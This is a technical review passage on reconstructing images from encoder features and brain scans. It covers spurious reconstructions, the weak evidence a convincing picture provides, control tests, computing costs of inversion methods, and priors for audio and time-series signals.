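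Either the encoder had discarded what distinguishes one mask from another, or the generator could not generate masks. To find out, Bordes and colleagues kept the encoder, which had been trained only on ImageNet, and trained a second RCDM on Cityscapes masks. Its reconstructions almost matched the originals. They conclude that the failures on unfamiliar images were mostly due to the generator.

The conclusion is sound for the masks, because the encoder and its features were identical in both runs. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the features. Street masks resemble one another, with road at the bottom and sky at the top, so a generator trained on them would draw a plausible street whatever features it received. The close match to particular masks suggests that the features also contributed. Bordes and colleagues show this match in a figure but do not measure it, so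 it would be useful to count how often each reconstruction is closer to its own mask than to other masks.

A wrong or highly variable reconstruction of an unusual image is poor evidence that the encoder lost information. Bordes and colleagues recommend training or fine-tuning the generator on the kind of image under study. This removes one source of error, but it also fits the prior to those images, which makes it easier to mistake a typical scene for a recovered one.

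### Convincing pictures from brain scans

The most thorough investigation of this mistake comes from neuroscience. Several groups have tried to reconstruct what a person is looking at from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. In their pipelines, a *translator*, often a linear regression, predicts an encoder's features from the scan, and a generator turns the predicted features into a picture.

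In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two pipelines that use CLIP features and text-guided diffusion models, and compared them with an older method called iCNN. iCNN predicts VGG19 layer features from brain activity, then searches for an image that matches them, using a pretrained generator as its prior. It does not rely on captions.

They ran all three on two datasets. The text-guided pipelines had originally been tested on the first, the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people in the scanner saw everyday photographs from COCO. The second, Deeprecon, has test photographs from categories absent from its training set, as well as simple artificial shapes. Both text-guided pipelines captured the content of the Natural Scenes photographs. On Deeprecon, they still produced realistic pictures, but these were much less accurate, and even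 plain geometric shapes became realistic pictures quite unlike the originals. iCNN gave faithful results on both datasets.

Deeprecon has about 8,000 scans per person and the Natural Scenes Dataset has 30,000, so a shortage of data might explain some of the difference. Shirakawa and colleagues therefore ran further tests within the larger dataset.

**Variety of the photographs.** A two-dimensional map of the captions' CLIP features showed only about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test sets overlapped heavily, and many test photographs closely matched training photographs in both subject and layout.

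A test photograph counted as identified if the features predicted from its scan were closer to its own features than to those of any of the 8,859 training images. This almost never happened with CLIP features, but identification was moderately successful with features from the middle layers of VGG19.

They removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tested whether the translator could place scans from that cluster. Accuracy was often 0%. A control trained on the same number of scans, with no cluster excluded, did far better, so the failure came from the missing cluster rather than the smaller amount of data.

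They scrambled the scans by shuffling each voxel's values across the test images, which should have destroyed all information about any particular photograph. They then followed a selection procedure from one of the original studies, generating five pictures and keeping the one most similar to the photograph. Some of the results still looked convincing, so a convincing example can arise with no usable signal. The published examples do not show how often this happened.

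A property of linear regression helps to explain these results. Its prediction for a new scan is always a weighted sum of the training features:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

If the training features form a few clusters, the predictions tend to stay near those clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, adds that thousands of training vectors could in principle combine to reach a much larger space. In practice, regularised regression favours the directions in which the training features vary most.

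In a final test, the *recovery check*, Shirakawa and colleagues gave each generator the true features of a known photograph instead of features decoded from brain activity. Even then, the text-guided pipelines returned a scene with similar content that did not closely resemble the photograph, while iCNN returned a close likeness. Within one pipeline, the features of an image autoencoder recovered the photograph well, but the CLIP features did not. The text-guided pipelines therefore could not have reproduced what a person saw, even with a perfect brain scan.

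Shirakawa and colleagues describe the text-guided results as a mixture of classification and hallucination, in which the translator finds a familiar category and the diffusion model draws a typical member of it. Their detailed tests cover two pipelines and one person from each dataset, so they do not show that every brain-reconstruction method works this way. But the scrambled scans, the missing categories and the recovery check together make this explanation much more likely than an accurate reading of the visual scene.

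Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, reached a similar conclusion by limiting how much of the scan a pipeline could use. They compressed about 14,000 voxels into 50 numbers before reconstruction, and one of the pipelines that Shirakawa and colleagues tested still achieved 75% to 100% of its original score, depending on the measure. Pictures made from pure noise also scored well, so some of that percentage requires no brain data.

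### What carries over to artificial encoders

Researchers can compute an artificial encoder's features exactly for any image, without measurement noise, so no translator has to predict them from a scan. RCDM and FeatInv receive these exact features, and the failed identification of CLIP features is therefore not evidence against either method.

A related failure is still possible inside the generator. RCDM passes 2,048 features through a learned layer with 512 outputs. If the training photographs come from a few clusters, such a layer could learn to preserve the differences between clusters and little else. In simulations of linear regression, Shirakawa and colleagues found that adding clusters let the model identify new ones, even when the total amount of data stayed the same. The number of clusters it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. Variety in the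 training images may therefore matter more than their number, although a diffusion model could behave differently from a linear regression.

Studies of RCDM and FeatInv also have the problem of overlapping test sets, because they mostly invert ImageNet validation photographs, which belong to the same 1,000 classes as the generators' training images. Good results could partly come from the generators having trained on those classes. A more demanding test would be to train the generator on images without any dogs and then invert the features of a dog.

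In a brain study, the recovery check tests the generator separately from the translator. With an artificial encoder, every inversion of a known photograph is already a recovery check. A close and specific likeness shows that the encoder kept the information and the generator used it. If the likeness is poor, we can't tell which of them lost the information, as the Cityscapes masks illustrate.

### How much evidence a convincing picture provides

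Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, turn these findings into a general argument. Let T mean that a picture really carries information from its target, and let C mean that the picture looks convincing. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of T after seeing C = odds of T before × Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a convincing picture supports T. It depends on how often convincing pictures appear without the target information.

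Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with assumed numbers. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, because the diffusion model makes nearly everything look realistic. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06. Someone who started with even odds that a reconstruction was genuine would raise the probability only to 51% after seeing that it looked realistic.

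A harder test than realism is whether the same picture can be matched to its source among 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones pass by chance 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. A pass then raises the probability that the reconstruction is genuine from 50% to about 99%.

Realism was once a more useful sign. When generators were poor, a sharp, natural picture was hard to produce without good information about the target, so Pr(C | not T) was low. Better generators have raised it. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that no processing after the recording can increase the information about the target. Likewise, in feature inversion, a better generator models photographs in general more accurately and can extract more of what h contains, but h is still its only source of information about the particular photograph.

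Selection weakens the evidence further. If spurious pictures pass a test with probability γ and a researcher keeps the best of m independent attempts, at least one passes with probability

1 − (1 − γ)^m

With γ = 0.02 and m = 20, this is 33%. If a genuine reconstruction passes 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio drops from 45 for a single attempt to 2.7 for the best of 20.

The effect of selection also depends on what the researcher compares the images with. In the brain study, choosing among five pictures by comparing them with the true photograph added information about the answer. Shirahama and colleagues kept whichever of several guided images had features that best matched h. That comparison uses only information the method already has, so it is a legitimate part of the inversion, as long as every control goes through the same selection.

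Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that their main example comes from their own earlier work. Their argument also leaves open what "not T" means, and the value of Pr(C | not T) depends on it. For an encoder, "not T" could mean that the features carry no information at all, or that they specify only the class. A picture of a brown dog might be strong evidence against the first alternative and almost none against the second, so a study has to state which one it tested.

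### Why re-encoding and FID are not enough

The two most common checks on a diffusion-based inversion are re-encoding, which concerns the likelihood p(h | x) in Bayes' rule, and FID, which concerns the prior p(x).

A method can pass both the re-encoding check and FID and still mislead the reader. If an encoder ignores the ground beneath a cow, a cow on grass and the same cow on a beach have identical features, so both images pass the re-encoding check perfectly. If most real cows stand on grass, a correct sampler will also produce mostly cows on grass, and its FID will be good. Neither check can show whether the grass came from the features or the prior, because re-encoding can't detect anything the encoder ignores, and FID doesn't involve h.

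Jin and colleagues provide evidence that FID can even move in the wrong direction. They modified an existing method for repairing photographs by changing only how each step uses the prior. At each step, the new version moves the noisy image slightly against the direction the diffusion model proposes, recomputes the proposal there, and applies the new proposal to the original noisy image. They tested the change on 1,000 face photographs. Three readers compared the old and new results, first without the original photograph and then with it. The table counts the photographs for which a majority preferred one version.

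| Task | FID, old to new | PSNR, old to new | Prefer new : old, original hidden | Prefer new : old, original shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a missing square | 45.4 to 50.4 | 19.7 to 20.4 | 68 : 6 | 102 : 10 |
| Undo Gaussian blur | 33.5 to 36.6 | 17.7 to 17.8 | 7 : 6 | 25 : 4 |
| Undo motion blur | 35.9 to 39.1 | 18.6 to 18.7 | 2 : 4 | 23 : 5 |

FID became worse on all three tasks, while the pictures became slightly closer to the originals. For the blurred photographs, readers had no clear preference until they saw the original, as one would expect if the errors were plausible details. The effect is small, since readers expressed no majority preference for at least 97% of the blurred faces. Results on ImageNet photographs were mixed. Still, the experiment shows that a better FID does not guarantee a more faithful reconstruction.

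Similarity measures can also fail if they use the same feature space as the reconstruction method. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a reanalysis in which pictures made from predicted CLIP features differed substantially from their targets. In a choice between the target and one other image, comparing CLIP features still identified the target about 75% of the time, while pixel correlation, which does not depend on CLIP, was close to chance.

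### Control tests

The tests below each target a different explanation for a detail in a reconstruction.

| Test | Procedure | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery check | Invert the features of a known, unusual input | The generator cannot draw this kind of input |
| Wrong or empty features | Give the generator another image's features, or zeros | The detail would have appeared anyway |
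| Random encoder | Repeat with an encoder whose weights are untrained | The encoder's training made no difference |
| Second generator | Repeat with a different prior | The detail is peculiar to one generator |
| Retrieval | Identify the source among many similar images | The picture is only typical of its class |

One test is whether the method can recover an input that the generator would not normally produce, such as a blue apple or a cow on a beach. Success with a typical photograph is less informative, because the prior could have supplied most of it. If the method fails, one way to find out why is to use the same kind of generator on an early layer, whose features almost determine the image. If the picture is still wrong, the generator is probably the cause.

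**Wrong or empty features.** A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the generator received in training, so the picture it produces may not represent the prior well. Shuffling each feature separately across images may also create a combination that no photograph would produce. Using the complete features of another photograph avoids both problems.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose measuring the difference this makes. Adapted to an encoder, their score is

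D = average S(x̂(h), x₀) − average S(x̂(h′), x₀)

Here S is any measure of similarity, x₀ is the source image, x̂(h) is the picture reconstructed from its features h, and h′ is the features of another photograph. The reconstructions from h and h′ start from the same random noise. If D is near zero, the features contribute almost nothing to the score.

The result depends on the choice of h′. Suppose that the average similarity is 0.80 with the correct features of a spaniel, 0.70 with another spaniel's features, and 0.40 with a truck's. Of the total drop of 0.40, 0.30 reflects the kind of object and only 0.10 reflects this particular dog. A study that used only the truck's features as h′ would greatly overstate how much individual detail the picture contains. Zhang, Liang and Zhou stress that nobody has validated the score on independent data, and that even a clear drop within a category does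 not confirm every visible detail.

Mayo and colleagues vary the amount of information instead. Their method would also work for artificial encoders. One could compress h to fewer and fewer numbers, retrain the generator each time, and see how quickly the picture gets worse. If 50 numbers work as well as the full 2,048, either the rest of h is redundant or the generator was not using it.

An untrained encoder with random weights is a poor test of what the generator would draw with no information, because an untrained network still transmits information, as Spiridonov and colleagues found. This control is useful for testing whether training taught the encoder to preserve or discard something. If the trained and untrained encoders give equally detailed pictures, the detail cannot be credited to training.

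**Second generator.** The most useful second generator has a very different prior, such as an untrained network or one trained on another kind of image. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) considers using a generator trained on bedrooms to recover faces. If this generator produces the right face, the result can't be explained by a learned prior for faces, because the generator was trained only on bedrooms. It can succeed when the data constrain the image strongly and the search optimises the generator's starting noise to fit them. With weaker constraints, or without such a search, it may fail, as the ImageNet generator did on street masks, so disagreement between generators is harder to interpret than agreement.

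Two generators trained on the same photographs would provide a much weaker check, since both would have learned that cows stand on grass.

**Retrieval.** The candidates have to be similar to the source. In a *pairwise* test, the reconstruction has to be closer to its source than to one other image. Shirakawa and colleagues calculate what happens when a method recovers only the category. With k equally common categories, and a probability q of choosing correctly when the two images belong to different ones, the expected accuracy is

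(1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q

With q = 1, this gives a pairwise accuracy of 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, even though the method cannot tell apart any two images from the same category. In their experiment with missing categories, pairwise accuracy often stayed above chance although the translator failed to identify the category.

Bordes and colleagues' ranking of 50,000 images is a far more demanding test. With 50 images per class, a generator that captured only the class would put the source first about once in 50 attempts. DINO's near-perfect ranks are therefore strong evidence that the samples carry information about the individual photograph. They are not evidence that every visible detail is accurate, because a background that DINO ignored would not affect the ranking. Repeating the ranking with a different encoder would test more of the picture.

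The most direct way to test whether the features record a particular detail is to change that detail in the source image. If a researcher replaces the grass under a cow with sand and the samples change to sand, the features contain information about the ground. If the samples still show grass, the researcher can measure how much the edit changed the features. A large change would suggest that the generator failed to use the information, and almost no change would suggest that the encoder did not record it.

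### The case for a strong prior

A prior can also be too weak to produce a picture that people can interpret. Bordes and colleagues argue that a search from noise can find an image that has the right features but is far from any natural image, whereas RCDM is designed to produce images that have the right features and also look natural. This is why RCDM's samples showed more clearly than the Deep Image Prior's pictures that the supervised encoder had lost the background.

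A strong prior can also recover information that a weak one misses. Shirakawa and colleagues inverted the layers of VGG19 with three priors and judged by eye how deep they could go and still recover the original image. Pixel optimisation worked up to about the 11th of the 19 layers, an untrained generator up to the 13th, and a generator trained on natural images up to the 15th. The 15th layer's features were the same in each case, but only the trained generator could recover the image from them, because it ruled out unnatural candidates.

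In the VGG19 comparison, the success of inversion depended on the prior. This suggests that Onoo and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that inversion will retrieve any information about the input that is present in the features. A failed inversion with a weak prior may miss information that the layer holds, and a successful one with a strong prior may include detail that came from the prior rather than the layer.

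Which error matters more depends on the purpose. Someone assessing a privacy risk wants to know what an attacker could guess about a photograph. A real attacker would also know that cows usually stand on grass, so the strongest available prior is the right one, and a correct guess about the grass counts as a leak whether or not the encoder recorded it. Someone studying the encoder needs to separate what the features contribute from what the prior supplies, for example by comparing how often grass appears in reconstructions from the photograph's own features and in reconstructions from the features of a cow photographed on a beach.

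## What the methods cost to run

Many of the control tests above need far more reconstructions than the few a typical paper shows. How many are practical depends on when the method does its computing. Pixel searches, Deep Image Prior (DIP) searches and guided sampling start again for every image. Decoders and conditional diffusion models need a training run for every encoder and layer, but each image then takes less computation.

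### Reported running times

The table gives published figures. The L40, A100 and RTX 3090 are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). FIA-Flow is a fast diffusion-based method described at the end of this section.

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per image | Hardware | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pixel search | None | 6 seconds | GPU, model not stated | 2014 |
| Decoder for one AlexNet layer | 15 to 60 passes through the training images | 5 milliseconds | GPU, model not stated | 2015 |
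| DIP on ResNet-50 | None | 3,000 steps | Not stated | 2020 |
| FeatInv | 45 to 60 hours | 4.3 seconds (50 steps) | Two L40s to train, one to sample | 2025 |
| FIA-Flow | 128,000 training steps | One step | A100s | 2025 |
| Pixel search on ResNet-18 | None | 24.4 seconds (2,000 steps) | One RTX 3090 | 2026 |
| Source-grounded inversion of ResNet-18 | Calibration on 4,096 images | 0.14 seconds | One RTX 3090 | 2026 |

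The first two rows come from Dosovitskiy and Brox, who compared Mahendran and Vedaldi's search with their own decoder. The decoder was about 1,200 times faster per image, but that figure excludes the time needed to train it, and each layer of AlexNet needed a separate decoder. Both times are of historical interest only, since hardware and encoders have changed so much.

The newer pixel search, which Shu ran as a baseline, took four times as long as the early one, even on a much later GPU. Running time also depends on the encoder and the number of steps. Shu's search took about 12 milliseconds per step.

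That figure allows a rough estimate of the time DIP takes, since Ericsson and colleagues report only the number of steps. At about 12 milliseconds each, 3,000 steps would take about 37 seconds. The real time was probably longer on similar hardware, because ResNet-50 is larger than ResNet-18 and each DIP step also runs and updates a generator. Ericsson and colleagues inverted 14 encoders on 15 datasets, so even one image per dataset required 210 searches and 630,000 steps. The 10,000-step searches that Onoo and colleagues ran would take at least two minutes each at the same speed.

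Guided sampling avoids training but needs a lot of computing for each image. Shirahama and colleagues' schedule has 12,960 repetitions. If each took as long as one FeatInv step, about 0.09 seconds, one run would take about 19 minutes. They ran the method three times per photograph, which would bring the total to nearly an hour. This estimate is rough because the two methods do different work at each step.

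Zhang and colleagues' search for the right starting noise is similarly demanding, with 30,000 denoising steps forwards and as many backwards for each image. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) also uses a pretrained diffusion model to reconstruct images from the features of large vision models, and repeats its search for every image.

RCDM's training time is harder to estimate. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* reports several hundred thousand training iterations per generator, but that gives little indication of the hours needed without the batch size and hardware.

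### When training pays off

Neukirch and colleagues trained each FeatInv generator for 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs, which is 90 to 120 GPU-hours. They then produced 10,000 samples in about 12 hours on one GPU, or 4.3 seconds each. Let T be the training cost, s the time that a search takes per image, and g the time that the trained generator takes. Training becomes cheaper overall after

N = T / (s − g)

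images. With T at 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 seconds, and an assumed search time of 60 seconds, N is 360,000 / 55.7, or about 6,500 images. The result depends heavily on the assumed search time.

| Search time per image | Images before training pays off |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 214,000 |
| 24.4 seconds | 18,000 |
| 60 seconds | 6,500 |
| 2 minutes | 3,100 |
| 19 minutes | 320 |

Training would never save time over a search that takes less than 4.3 seconds. Guided sampling needs no training but takes 19 minutes per image, so a trained method becomes faster overall within a few hundred images, even counting the training time.

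These figures don't account for differences in GPU speed. They are also based on running searches one at a time, as Shu did. A GPU can often process images faster in batches. Shu's own inversion method took 139 milliseconds for a single image but averaged 58 milliseconds per image over a run of 1,024. If running searches together cut the assumed 60 seconds to 30, the break-even point would rise to about 14,000 images.

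### Comparing eight representations

Searches are better suited to comparing encoders, because the same search program works for all of them while each representation needs its own generator. A study that inverts the backbone and projector outputs of four encoders would have to train eight generators before it could produce any pictures. This would take 800 GPU-hours, or 15 to 20 days if the generators were trained one after another on two GPUs.

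The next table gives the total cost in GPU-hours, again assuming 60 seconds per search.

| Photographs per representation | Searches | Eight generators |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 801 |
| 1,000 | 133 | 810 |
| 6,500 | 867 | 862 |
| 50,000 | 6,667 | 1,280 |

The break-even point is still about 6,500 photographs per representation, but the study now needs about 52,000 reconstructions in total to reach it. A qualitative comparison rarely needs that many. For 100 photographs, the generators would take about 60 times as much computation as searches.

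The methods produce different things, so the choice between them doesn't depend on compute alone. The clearer pictures from a trained generator may justify 800 GPU-hours, but that is a lot of compute for a first look.

### Costs outside the final training run

A reported training time usually covers only the configuration that worked. Neukirch and colleagues state that they trained about five times more models before they reached their final setup. If each discarded model took as long to train as a final one, every generator they kept required about 600 GPU-hours in total, and the break-even point rises from 6,500 to 39,000 images. Both figures may be lower in practice, because researchers often stop unpromising runs early. Anyone who adopts the finished setup avoids much of this extra training, though a new kind of encoder may need more trials.

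Searches need tuning too, but a poor setting wastes only a minute or so, whereas a poor design for a generator can waste days.

Computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples drawn from each representation. With seven samples per photograph, as in some of the RCDM comparisons, FeatInv would take 84 hours for 10,000 photographs instead of 12. The 59 samples needed for a good chance of seeing one cow off the grass would take just over four minutes for a single photograph. Repeating a search from several starting points multiplies its computing time in the same way, so with seven reconstructions per photograph, training starts to save time after about 920 photographs instead of 6,500.

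Changing the encoder can mean training a new generator. Further training changes what each feature means, so a generator fitted to the old features may reconstruct inputs incorrectly from the new ones. Following an encoder as it learns therefore takes a lot of compute. Ericsson and colleagues estimated that training a leading self-supervised encoder took around 20 GPU-days, or 480 GPU-hours, on the hardware of the time. Training a generator for each of five stages of that run would take about as much compute as training the encoder.

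Shu's source-grounded method has a smaller version of the same problem. Its calibrated maps fail on a different version of the network, so they must be refitted whenever the network changes. The maps also take up 0.83 GiB of memory for ResNet-18 and 15.5 GiB for ConvNeXt-B. Shu leaves calibration time out of the comparison with the search, so that comparison doesn't give an exact break-even point. The method saves about 24 seconds per image, so it takes about 150 images to make up for each hour of calibration. This saving matters only to someone who has the original photograph.

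### Reusing a pretrained generator

Much of the computation in training a generator goes into learning what photographs look like. FeatInv avoids this by freezing an existing diffusion model and training only the part that feeds the features into it. This training took three passes through ImageNet, compared with 15 to 60 for Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders, which were trained from scratch. However, each FeatInv pass involves a much larger network, so the reduction in computation is smaller than the pass counts suggest.

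FIA-Flow, the method that Ren and colleagues developed to study privacy attacks, trains even less of its generator. It freezes the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and adds a *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). For a weight matrix W, this replaces W with

W + BA

where B has only four columns and A only four rows. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. A separate network, trained in full, converts the encoder's features into the compressed image code that Stable Diffusion uses.

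Ren and colleagues trained the two parts one after the other, each for 64,000 steps of eight images. In total, the parts processed about a million images, counting repeats, roughly a quarter of FeatInv's 3.8 million. The training set had 4,096 different photographs, so an attacker would not need to collect many pairs of images and features.

They also tried smaller training sets on the last stage of ResNet-50 and counted how often a ResNet-50 classifier assigned the reconstruction to the original photograph's true class. It did so for 36.8% of test images after training on 4,096 photographs and for 27.7% after training on 128. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 128 photographs can cover at most 12.8% of them. More than half of the successes after training on 128 photographs must therefore have come from classes absent from the training set, which means the method had learned something general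 about translating features into pictures.

### Sampling in fewer steps

A sampler can skip many of the 1,000 steps in the original diffusion recipe by using the network's current estimate of the finished picture to jump ahead to a much less noisy stage. FeatInv takes 50 steps. At the same speed per step, 1,000 steps would take 86 seconds, which is longer than the assumed search, so training would never save time overall.

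FIA-Flow needs only one step because it doesn't start from noise. Its first network turns the features into a rough image code z_s, which is already fairly close to the code z_x of the original photograph. The second network learns the direction of the straight path between them:

z_t = (1 − t) z_s + t z_x

The direction z_x − z_s is the same at every point on this path. If the network v predicts it correctly at the start, a single addition completes the journey:

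ẑ = z_s + v(z_s, 0)

Any error in that prediction goes directly into the result, so a good first estimate is important. Stable Diffusion's decoder then turns ẑ into a picture.

Ren and colleagues tested different step counts, again on the last stage of ResNet-50, and found that extra steps improved some results and worsened others. The last column gives the share of reconstructions that show the same main object as the original, as judged by a language model from descriptions of the two pictures.

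| Steps | PSNR (decibels) | Correct class | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 19.6 | 38.2% | 37.3% |
| 10 | 19.2 | 36.9% | 38.3% |

One denoising step gives the closest match in pixels, but five steps double the share of reconstructions with a recognisable main object. The absolute shares deserve little weight, because the one-step share was 18.0% with one language model as the judge and 66.2% with another. Going from five steps to ten doubles the denoising network's computation for almost no gain.

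Ren and colleagues also report that one step of their method beats 200 steps of conventional diffusion, which reached the correct class only 4.5% of the time. The first network alone, without diffusion, scored 4.4%, so the conventional diffusion apparently did not improve on its starting point. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that many-step diffusion is worse in general.

The one-step method adds no random noise, so the same features always produce the same picture. This matters more for studying encoders than for attacking them, because an attacker may need only one good guess, while someone studying the encoder also wants to see which details vary across reconstructions. Seven FeatInv samples take about 30 seconds and can at least begin to show this variation.

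## Sound, sensor data and specialist images

FeatInv and FIA-Flow start from a generator pretrained on photographs. Someone inverting an encoder for heart recordings may have no comparable generator. Methods that use no pretrained generator also depend on properties of photographs, though less obviously.

| Assumption | Where the methods use it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring values are related | Total variation, convolutional generators | The overtones of a musical note lie far apart in a spectrogram |
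| A pattern means the same thing wherever it appears | Convolutions, which apply one filter at every position | Moving a pattern up the frequency axis changes its pitch |
| A large pretrained generator exists | FeatInv, guided sampling | Generators for music may never have trained on singing |
| A viewer can judge the result at a glance | Every comparison by eye | Few people can tell whether a tissue slide is right |

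### Why a spectrogram is not a photograph

Many audio encoders take a *spectrogram* as input. To make one, a program cuts a recording into short overlapping windows and measures how strong each frequency is in each window. The result is a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. It looks like an image, so researchers often process it with networks designed for images.

If the recording has 16,000 samples per second and each window is 1,022 samples long, the rows of the grid are about 15.7 Hz apart. A note at 220 Hz also contains overtones at 440, 660 and 880 Hz, which appear 14 rows apart. A convolution filter that covers three rows cannot cover two of these frequencies at once.

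A cat in a photograph is still a cat if it moves to the left, but moving a sound up the frequency axis of a spectrogram raises its pitch. If the rows are evenly spaced in hertz, the move also changes the character of the sound. For example, moving 220, 440 and 660 Hz up by 110 Hz gives 330, 550 and 770 Hz, but a real note at 330 Hz has overtones at 660 and 990 Hz.

*Deep Audio Prior* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2019) adds that sounds can stop abruptly. A dog can bark and then be silent, while an object in a video moves continuously.

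The other difficulty is *phase*, which records where a wave is in its cycle. A full spectrogram stores a strength and a phase for every entry, but many encoders receive only the strengths. Reconstructing the waveform also requires the phases, so the method has to infer or invent them.

Phase also makes squared error a poor measure of how similar two sounds are. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough. The delayed tone sounds the same, but its squared error is four times that of silence. If the features contain no information about the phase, a decoder trained on the squared error of the waveform would learn to produce silence, because that is the average over all phases.

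Drawing a full spectrogram, including phases, doesn't remove the problem. Balušík and Rajmic (2026) explain in *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior* that because the windows overlap, the grid contains more numbers than the recording. Most grids of that size are therefore not the spectrogram of any sound, however plausible they look.

### Rebuilding the untrained prior for sound

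A convolutional generator fits photographs faster than noise, but this may not hold for sound. In *Deep Audio Priors Emerge from Harmonic Convolutional Networks* (2020), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested ordinary convolutional networks on steady tones at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 Hz with added noise. The networks fitted the tones and the noise at the same pace, so stopping the fitting early would not have separated them.

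Their solution changes which entries a filter combines. An ordinary filter at frequency f reads the rows next to f. A *harmonic convolution* reads the multiples of f:

y(f, t) = Σ w_{k,j} · x(k·f, t + j), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, … and nearby times j

A single filter can respond to a note and its overtones together. Networks with such filters modeled sound well enough to restore damaged recordings without training data.

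Tian and colleagues kept an ordinary image generator and put the knowledge about sound elsewhere. Their method, Deep Audio Prior, separates a recording of two mixed sounds. Two generators each draw the spectrogram of one sound, and two more networks each draw a mask that switches a sound on or off:

mixture ≈ S₁ · M₁ + S₂ · M₂

The method includes three assumptions about sound:

- **Sounds change gradually.** The method cuts the spectrogram into successive frames. The random input for each frame is the previous frame's input plus a small change, which makes the generator's output change slowly too. Later in the search, the method adds independent noise so that the generator can also fit sudden changes.
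- **Sources switch on and off.** Each mask has one value for all frequencies at a given moment, and a penalty pushes that value towards 0 or 1.
- **The two sounds differ.** Another penalty discourages the two generators from placing edges in the same parts of the spectrogram.

Tian and colleagues tested Deep Audio Prior on 150 mixtures made from 30 everyday sounds, such as barking, violins and rain. On a measure that compares the wanted sound with what remains of the other sound, it scored 3.9 decibels, while the best of three older methods that also need no training data scored −0.2. On a measure that counts all distortion, the scores were −1.6 and −3.4. A negative score means more distortion than signal, so the separated sounds were better than those from the older methods but still poor.

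*On the Design of Deep Priors for Unsupervised Audio Restoration* (Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2021) connects distant rows more simply, using *dilated* convolutions, which leave gaps between the entries they read. With a dilation of 32, a three-row filter spans 65 rows, enough to reach from a 220 Hz note to several of its overtones. The paper's generator doubles the dilation with each layer, from 2 to 32. It also has *dense connections*, which pass each layer's output to all later layers in the same block.

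The table gives average scores in decibels for 50 clips of each kind. The first two columns are for removing random noise, and the last is for filling short gaps.

| Generator | Noisy speech | Noisy piano | Speech with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | 6.85 | 9.17 | 7.27 |
| Same dilation in every layer | 7.18 | 9.11 | 7.18 |
| Doubling dilation | 7.68 | 10.68 | 7.95 |
| Doubling dilation, dense connections | 8.15 | 12.50 | 10.01 |

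Dilation alone made little difference until it grew with depth. Dense connections, which have no particular link to overtones, account for more than half of the total gain on piano and three-quarters on gaps. The results are therefore better evidence for the design as a whole than for the importance of reaching the overtones. In one denoising example, the design needed about a tenth as many steps as a generator with harmonic convolutions.

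These spectrogram methods can handle phase if the generator outputs it. The generator used by Narayanaswamy and colleagues produces two numbers per spectrogram entry, which together give strength and phase. The one in *Deep Audio Waveform Prior* (Turetzky, Michelson and colleagues, 2022) produces the waveform directly, without a spectrogram. It uses parts of Demucs, a network designed to separate the instruments in a song, with freshly initialised weights.

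They then rebuilt the network piece by piece to find the source of its bias toward clean sound. The original recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 decibels. Convolutions alone raised this to about 3.1. Adding *recurrent* layers, which process the sound in order and retain information from earlier steps, raised it to 5.4, while attention layers in the same place raised it to only 3.3. Each figure is an average over 20 clips.

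The prior failed when the damage resembled the sound. It reduced echoes that died away within 0.2 seconds by about 5 decibels, but not those that lasted 0.5 seconds. The denoising scores are also optimistic, because Turetzky and colleagues took them from the best moment in each run, which they found by comparing the output with the clean recording. A feature inversion can't fairly choose its stopping point that way.

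A generator may not be the best prior for sound at all. Balušík and Rajmic fill gaps with a formula related to total variation. In a steady tone, the phase advances by a predictable amount from one window to the next. Their method estimates that advance, cancels it, and then penalises any change that remains along each row:

penalty = Σ | X′(f, t) − X′(f, t + 1) |

where X′ is the spectrogram after the correction. Steady tones cost almost nothing and random noise costs a lot. In listening tests, the results were better than those of an untrained generator designed for filling gaps in audio, at every gap length and with much less computation.

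All these priors were tested on damaged recordings, not on encoder features. A prior that works for restoring recordings may also work for inverting features, but an encoder can discard information that noise and gaps leave intact, such as exact pitch.

### A one-dimensional version for time series

Ravula and Dimakis (2019), in *One-dimensional Deep Image Prior for Time Series Inverse Problems*, came closer to feature inversion. They replaced the generator's two-dimensional filters with filters that slide along time, and reconstructed a signal x from a small set of measurements y = Ax. The matrix A plays the part of a linear encoder. The search minimises

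‖y − A g_θ(z)‖² + λ Σ | x_i − x_{i−1} |, with x = g_θ(z)

The tests used two-second recordings of a whale, a drum beat and a speech, hourly air-pollution readings from an Italian town, and artificial tones that slide in pitch. The generator fitted a natural signal much faster than noise, as it does with photographs.

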